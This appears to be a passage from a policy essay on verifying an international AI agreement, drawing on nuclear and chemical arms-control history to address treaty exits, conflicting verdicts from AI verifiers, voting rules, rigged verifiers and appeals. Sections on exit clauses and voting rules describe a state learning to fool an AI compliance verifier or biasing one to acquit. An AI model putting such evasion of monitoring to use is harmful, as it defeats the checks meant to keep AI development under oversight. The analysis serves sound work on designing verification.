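Although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had no end date, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text* ends the right to inspect after 13 years. It gives each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10. The treaty entered into force in June 1988, so the last inspections took place in 2001. A US opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019) dates Russia's secret development of a forbidden missile to the mid-2000s, after the American right to inspect had ended.

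In January 2019 Russia showed the disputed missile to foreign officials. The United States stayed away, because seeing a parked missile would not show how far it could fly. On 2 February the United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The United States said it might revoke the notice if Russia complied in time, but the treaty lapsed on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. A notice period therefore gives the remaining state time to prepare as well as to negotiate.

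On 22 May 2020, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left on 22 November, according to Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question*. It accused Russia of blocking American flights over Kaliningrad and of using its own flights to identify critical infrastructure to target (The Moscow Times (2021)). After the US exit, the remaining members, many of them American allies, could still photograph Russia. The encyclopedia article *Treaty on Open Skies* reports that Russia left partly because these allies could not guarantee that they would keep the information from Washington. Evidence from an AI verifier could cause the same dispute if state A left but its allies stayed.

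Russia ended cooperation under New START without leaving it. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but none had taken place since they were paused during the pandemic. On 21 February 2023 Russia announced a suspension but said it would still respect the limits on weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*. The treaty contains no right to suspend, and the United States called the move legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response. According to an analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, the treaty amounted to good-faith commitments without inspections or data exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

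Russia suspended New START in 2023, which let it end verification at once, without the three months' notice it needed to withdraw. An AI agreement with a strict exit clause but no rule on suspension would have the same gap, and the consequences would be worse. American satellites could still count Russian missile silos and submarines after the suspension, but a state's satellites could not show what its rival's chips were computing.

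### Iran's cameras and its bombed nuclear sites

In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from some of the agency's cameras, including those in its centrifuge workshops. The cameras kept running, but the recordings stayed in Iran and inspectors couldn't watch them. Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022, as the agency's board was censuring it. The IAEA later said it could not reconstruct a complete record of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

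A would face the same danger, because B holds the job records and A can't restore a deleted record from its hashes. The states could keep encrypted copies in a third country and split the key. B would have to accept some risk that someone will one day break the encryption.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by law. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that more nuclear facilities were hit in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In October 2026, the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access.

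On 13 November the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran had declined to discuss resuming them, citing the security situation (News.at, *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*, 2026). Six days later, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency still could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

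The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical obstacle to access. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). He had a point, since the attacks did interrupt the inspections, but a state with a genuine reason for stopping an inspection may also be hiding something. An AI agreement should say in advance how checks would resume after an attack on a data centre, perhaps starting with remote readings and a recount of the chips.

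### What an exit clause would have to settle

If B left, A could not be sure that B had deleted its copies of the verifier's weights. If other states continued to use the verifier, they would have to assume that B was practising how to fool it, or selling disguises to someone who was. They would need to retrain it, preferably with different examples, before relying on it again. In an agreement between A and B alone, this would matter only if they later wanted to restart inspections.

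B's engineers would also remember the verifier's weaknesses. The agreement could require both states to report known faults during the notice period, but B would have little reason to reveal its best way of deceiving the verifier. A long notice period would at least give the remaining members time to build a replacement.

B should have to keep its stored evidence for the full agreed period even after leaving, and A should have to keep protecting whatever it learned, as a departing space station partner must. Neither duty would be easy to enforce. If unlocking the evidence required key shares from both states, B could make it permanently unreadable by destroying its share. To prevent this, B could deposit its share with a third party when it gave notice of withdrawal, for use only in an agreed audit environment outside B.

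A more immediate problem is what to do with A's computers in B's data centre. B won't let A take them home because their memory may contain B's secrets, and A won't let B open them because they may contain A's secret verifier. Engineers from both states could jointly destroy the memory and processors, then send the rest back to A. The states should agree on the method before installing anything, since they may barely be cooperating by the time one of them withdraws.

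Nuclear diplomacy has made little progress with such terms. Security Council Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, encouraged suppliers to secure the return of nuclear material and equipment if the recipient left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also urged states to make permanent inspections a condition of supply. Ford notes that the resolution was not binding and that no other proposal of this kind had led to action.

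### Leaving the 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter terms for AI. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, at least twice as long as under any treaty in the table. During that time it would have to remove from its territory, or permanently disable, its chip-making equipment and any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. After it left, other states could still take "Protective Actions" against it, from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The draft on the book's website has the same exit terms but puts an international agency in charge of the process.

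Such terms address the main danger of an exit, that the state starts a forbidden training run the next day. But a state usually leaves because it no longer wants to obey the agreement, and the draft then relies on it to give up its most valuable computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. Military threats against the United States or China would be far more dangerous to carry out. The withdrawal article also doesn't cover verification software, keys or stored evidence.

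The paper mentions three stronger options that are not in the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Or the United States and China could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if either withdrew.

A remote switch would work quickly, but B would have to trust that A would never use it during an unrelated crisis and that no hacker could reach it. Licences that expired after a few weeks would be less dangerous, because the governments would have time to talk before any chips stopped. Leaving an agreement usually frees a state from its limits, but under these licences B would still need A's cooperation to keep its chips running. Both governments would have to accept that dependence before signing.

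## Resolving conflicting verdicts

Two separately built verifiers will probably disagree about some record every day, and a state can't respond to each disagreement by leaving the agreement. Suppose B declares that a job on 2,000 chips spent 40 hours answering questions for a hospital. A's verifier marks the record non-compliant and B's marks it compliant. Cankaya proposes investigating such a mismatch but doesn't specify how, partly because he considers it a political question.

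### Why two verifiers might disagree

| Cause | What might have happened with the hospital job | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | A's cluster received an incomplete file | Compare the hashes of both inputs |
| Equipment failure | A memory fault changed a number | Repeat the run on other machines |
| Different thresholds | Both verifiers estimate a 30% chance of a violation, but A's flags anything above 20% and B's anything above 40% | Compare the estimates |
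| Model error | B's verifier overlooked signs that the model's weights had changed | Point to the passage and run the verifier again |
| Different readings of the treaty | Both noticed that B had adjusted the model for the hospital, but only A counts that as training | Exchange reasons |
| Bad faith | B built its verifier to pass such jobs, or A built its own to flag them | Look for a pattern over many records |

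A wrong diagnosis could waste months. If the real disagreement is about what counts as training, for instance, retraining either verifier won't settle it. The states should test the possible causes in a fixed order, starting with the tests that are easiest to run and reveal least about B.

### An escalation procedure

Each cluster would first confirm that it has the same input and judge the record again on a different machine. A changed verdict would suggest faulty equipment, since repeat runs should match exactly. This check might take minutes and would tell A almost nothing new about B.

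If the conflict remains, the verifiers exchange reasons. To limit leaks, each verifier might choose one of 16 numbered reasons and point to one of 1,024 parts of the record. This releases 14 bits per verifier, enough for A's verifier to report a suspected change to the weights in part 612. The stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, but engineers can check by removing part 612 and running the verifier again. If it still flags the record, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

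B could then load more evidence into the audit environment, such as the jobs before and after this one and copies of the model from the start and end of the job. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* similarly lets inspectors ask the host to explain anything ambiguous they find. If an object or building remains unexplained, they can have it photographed for their report.

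The third party's verifier would judge the record next. A and B should approve this verifier before any dispute arises, because afterwards each would prefer a verifier that seemed likely to rule in its favor.

Human inspectors come late in the procedure because they can't forget what they have read. Engineers from A, B and a neutral country would examine the chips and code, and interview B's staff. In a chemical weapons inspection, the host country's representatives attend the interviews and can object to a question as irrelevant, but the inspectors can record a refusal to answer.

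The governments have to settle any matter the inspectors can't. Chemical weapons inspectors write a factual report within ten days. They may attach differing observations, and the inspected state may add its own comments. The director-general asks the state to clear up any uncertainties and, if the state can't, informs the executive council. A and B's governments would need the same kind of report, including any dissents.

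The procedure needs deadlines, since a forbidden run on 20,000 chips could finish in three months. A and B might allow one day for the repeat, three for the reasons, seven for more evidence, two for the third verifier and fourteen for the inspectors. The case would reach the governments within 27 days. If B missed a deadline, the case would move to the next step automatically.

### Voting rules and false alarms

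The states also have to decide how many verifiers must flag a record before it counts as an accusation. Suppose that each verifier wrongly flags 1% of honest records and misses 10% of violations, and that their mistakes are independent.

Suppose two verifiers err independently, and each falsely flags 1% of honest records and misses 10% of violations. If an accusation requires both to flag a record, the false accusation rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, but the miss rate is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If one flag is enough, the miss rate falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but the false accusation rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

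With three verifiers and a majority vote, the two rates are

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

for false accusations and

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

for misses. The table applies these rates to 10,000 checks a day, all of honest records.

| Rule | False accusations | Missed violations | False accusations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Two must both accuse | 0.01% | 19% | 1 |
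| Either of two suffices | 1.99% | 1% | 199 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 3 |

Two of three seems to be the best rule if all three verifiers are honest. If A's verifier always accuses B and B's always acquits B, their votes cancel out and the third verifier decides alone. The rates then return to 1% and 10%, and anyone who controls the third verifier can choose the verdict.

Each state also has a reason to rig its verifier. If B alone rigs its verifier to always acquit, B is caught only when both A's verifier and the third accuse it, so its chance of getting away with a violation rises from 2.8% to 19%. A can cut that to 10% by making its own verifier always accuse. The states could catch such crude rigging by testing the verifiers on staged records, but a verifier biased only in close cases would be much harder to expose.

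A single flag is weak evidence even when nobody has tampered with the verifier. If one record in a thousand is a violation, 10,000 checks will include about ten violations. A verifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest records will flag nine of those violations and about 100 honest records, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. If a second, independent verifier has the same error rates, about 89% of the records that both flag will be violations. That percentage will be lower if the two verifiers tend to wrongly flag the same records.

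A and B don't have to use the same rule for every decision. A flag from either verifier could be enough to repeat a run, while an accusation could require much more evidence. Suppose each of the four steps before human inspection clears 90% of the remaining false alarms but wrongly clears 5% of the remaining real violations. The 199 daily false alarms would fall to one every 50 days, and about 81% of violations would still reach the inspectors. Requiring both verifiers to accuse would detect the same share of violations but produce 50 times as many false accusations. The 90% and 5% are guesses, and the states would have to measure the real figures in a test facility.

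### Error or malice

Even when both states accept that something is wrong, they may not know why. A hash could fail to match because B replaced a file or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The verifier deters very little if B can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if A treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

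A pattern over many records is more informative than any single mismatch. Random faults should be spread across B's chips and customers, so faults that occur only in one customer's jobs need an explanation. The total number of alarms is also informative. At 10,000 checks a day, honest records produce about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. If one record in a thousand is a violation, a verifier will raise about nine extra alarms a day, which is within the normal daily variation. Over 30 days there would be about 267 extra alarms, well beyond the normal variation of about 55.

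But if the verifier's true false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, honest records would also produce ten extra alarms a day, and B would look guilty. Cankaya therefore wants the states to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them before they rely on the system.

He also wants a procedure that always ends by attributing an anomaly to error or to malice. That may not be possible, because evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Syria's new government was helping the inspectors, and its army opened an investigation, but in May 2026 the inspectors were still waiting for the findings.

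A and B could allow a third outcome, "unexplained", with a modest consequence that requires no proof of intent. Each unexplained mismatch above an agreed number might give A one extra inspection. B would have a reason to keep its machines and records in good order, and wouldn't have to confess. The rule should exclude mismatches that only A's cluster reports, since A could otherwise gain inspections by giving wrong answers.

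### How chemical weapons inspectors handle disagreement

The OPCW tries to prevent disputes over laboratory results by letting more than one party test each sample. According to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis Lab*, inspectors divide a sample into eight parts. They give one to the inspected state, use two for tests on site and keep five in case laboratories elsewhere need them. At least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. If the inspected state doubts their results, it can test its own part.

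To qualify, each laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, according to OPCW (2026). A laboratory that fails can lose its approval temporarily or permanently, and it receives no real samples in the meantime, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. A and B could apply the same rule to their verifiers, removing the vote of any verifier that kept failing on staged records.

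Agreement between laboratories doesn't always end a dispute. In 2020 German experts found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been exposed to a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW's laboratory and others in France and Sweden confirmed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. Russia discussed a visit by OPCW experts but wouldn't accept the organisation's terms.

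When 45 states demanded an explanation from Russia in October 2021, Russia sent its own questions under the same article of the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Assessment of the Responses of France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom* then disputed the answers. The laboratories had identified the poison, but they could not show who had used it. Likewise, three verifiers might all detect a forbidden job in B's data centre without establishing whether B's government ordered it or a company hid it from the government.

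Five European states sent Russia another joint request for clarification in March 2026. Russia replied eight days later, and France wrote again in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Such exchanges can go on for years because the treaty requires a state to answer but can't ensure that the answer is convincing.

By July 2025 no member had demanded a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for improvised missions, including in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The host government was not the one accused of using poison in these five cases, so the missions are weak evidence of how an accused state would treat uninvited inspectors.

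A power that nobody uses is also hard to keep ready. OPCW inspectors still train for challenge inspections, but by May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for the inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. A and B should send human inspectors on a few routine cases every year, so that both sides get practice and a visit no longer amounts to an accusation.

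### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against long-range missiles. It also created the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum in Geneva where the two states discussed questions about compliance without a third party. *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) traces the idea to the first round of arms talks in 1969, when both sides expected that any agreement would lead to disputes.

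The Commission worked well when there was an innocent explanation. In 1973 the United States suspected that the Soviet Union was building forbidden missile silos. The Soviet side replied that the structures were bunkers for missile crews, as *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* recounts, and later American intelligence supported this. If the United States had made the charge in public, the Soviet Union might have been less willing to explain.

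In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because radars further inside could help guide a nationwide missile defence. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, the American commissioner told his Soviet counterpart that the station violated the treaty. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

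Both sides knew where the radar was and which way it faced, but they disagreed about its purpose. The Commission had no way to decide between them. In December 1986 an internal Soviet note conceded that the radar broke the treaty, but the government did not change its public account.

At a review of the treaty in August 1988, a senior Soviet official, Viktor Karpov, privately admitted that the radar was in the wrong place. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, he offered to restrict its beam and let Americans inspect the result. He later suggested that the two countries run it together. The United States refused, because such radars take years to build and the ban was meant to provide those years of warning. Karpov had also asked that, if the Soviet Union gave way, the Americans not "rub its nose in it."

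The review ended without agreement. The United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the radar came down (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). The Soviet government tried to save face by transferring the station to its Academy of Sciences (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). In October 1989, more than six years after the discovery, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

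The United States won this dispute because the Soviet Union wanted further agreements and had a leader willing to admit mistakes. The United States could also wait, because it could watch the unfinished radar by satellite the whole time. If B disputed the purpose of a three-month training run for six years, the model would be finished long before the dispute ended.

### The investigation that Russia ended

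In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russian and American support, created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The investigation's mandate had to be renewed regularly, and any of the council's five permanent members could veto a renewal. A late renewal in 2016 stopped the work for months, and many experienced staff left.

On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate, two days before the investigators' major report was due. The vote was 11 to 2, with China and Kazakhstan abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia's ambassador argued that the council should read the report before renewing the mandate, and said Russia would accept clear evidence of guilt. The report blamed Russia's ally, the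 Syrian government, for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia rejected the findings and demanded changes to how the investigators worked. It vetoed two more extensions, on 16 and 17 November, and the investigation ended (Sanders-Zakre 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*).

The request to see the report first had some logic, but it let Russia judge the investigators by their conclusion. A and B should set the investigators' mandate and methods before any case begins, and the mandate should continue unless both agree to end it.

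OPCW members got round the veto in 2018 by voting to set up their own team to identify attackers. In April 2020 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in March 2017. The executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but it did not. In April 2021 members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to the Oman Observer. Russia and China voted against. Newsday (2026) noted that it was the first time the organisation had punished a member this way.

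The suspension didn't make Syria's government comply. But after rebels overthrew it in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and by May 2026 the inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) points out that the amendment confirmed the inspectors' long-standing judgement that the original declaration was incomplete. Members restored Syria's rights on 9 July, though 19 of 26 questions remained open. The OPCW is also keeping evidence for investigators who may prosecute those responsible.

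A and B have no wider membership that could do the same. Syria was also a fairly weak state, and the same majority would have found it much harder to punish Russia or China.

### Rights of appeal

An inspected state needs a way to challenge a wrong verdict, and arms-control agreements have often neglected this. In 2026 a team at an AI safety hackathon coded 128 agreements for the power to inspect, the burden of compliance and the ability to contest a finding. The first two rose almost together across the agreements, while the ability to contest lagged behind both. Two-party agreements combined strong inspection powers with heavy obligations, while agreements with more members left more room for consultation but gave weaker powers to inspect.

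The team worked quickly and recorded whether a right exists, not whether anyone has managed to use it. A right to consult, for example, might be worthless against a powerful accuser. Some treaties also do better than the average. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspected state may watch the inspectors' work, keep duplicate samples and receive copies of the data about its facilities.

To appeal effectively, B would need the reasons for the accusation, a chance to rerun the verifier, and a hearing before a panel of engineers who had no part in the original decision. B couldn't rerun A's secret verifier, so the agreement could let that verifier's verdicts trigger an investigation but not count towards an accusation. B could also appeal just to gain time, so it should get only one appeal per case, with a deadline, and should have to keep the disputed job paused until the panel decides.

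### Can any tie-breaker bind a great power?

A and B could promise in advance to accept a neutral panel's decision, but they might not keep that promise. The United States and China, the most likely candidates for A and B, have each refused to accept an international ruling against them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and called the ruling void.

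Great powers also limit what outsiders may decide about them. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required that no sample collected on American soil leave the country for analysis. Inspectors could still use approved laboratories in the United States, but a state that suspected the Americans of cheating might not trust their results.

No panel could force B to shut down a training run, but it could determine what A may do in response. Similarly, the World Trade Organization can't change a country's laws, but it can authorise the winner of a dispute to impose tariffs on the loser. Even that requires some cooperation. The United States blocked new appointments to the organisation's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear new cases.

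The agreement could set responses in advance and match them to the strength of the evidence. An unresolved dispute might lead to more inspections. If a panel ruled against B, A might be allowed to stop selling it chips or suspend other cooperation. Releasing A from its own limits should be the last response, because a mistaken verdict could restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

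A verdict that nobody can enforce may still persuade other governments. Without a verdict, A's allies would have only A's word and perhaps some secret intelligence, as in the dispute over the alleged Chinese nuclear test. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had detected every known attempt at a serious violation, including one involving a banned Russian missile. Detecting the missile didn't save the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but NATO members publicly accepted the American finding two months before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. Before starting a secret run, B would have to weigh the damage it could suffer if other governments believed the verdict, such as lost trade or new alliances against it.

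How much the damage matters depends on what B still wants from other countries. The Soviet Union gave up its radar partly to get further arms agreements. Even a unanimous verdict might not stop a state that expected lasting dominance, but it would still warn A. That warning could be enough if the run had weeks left.
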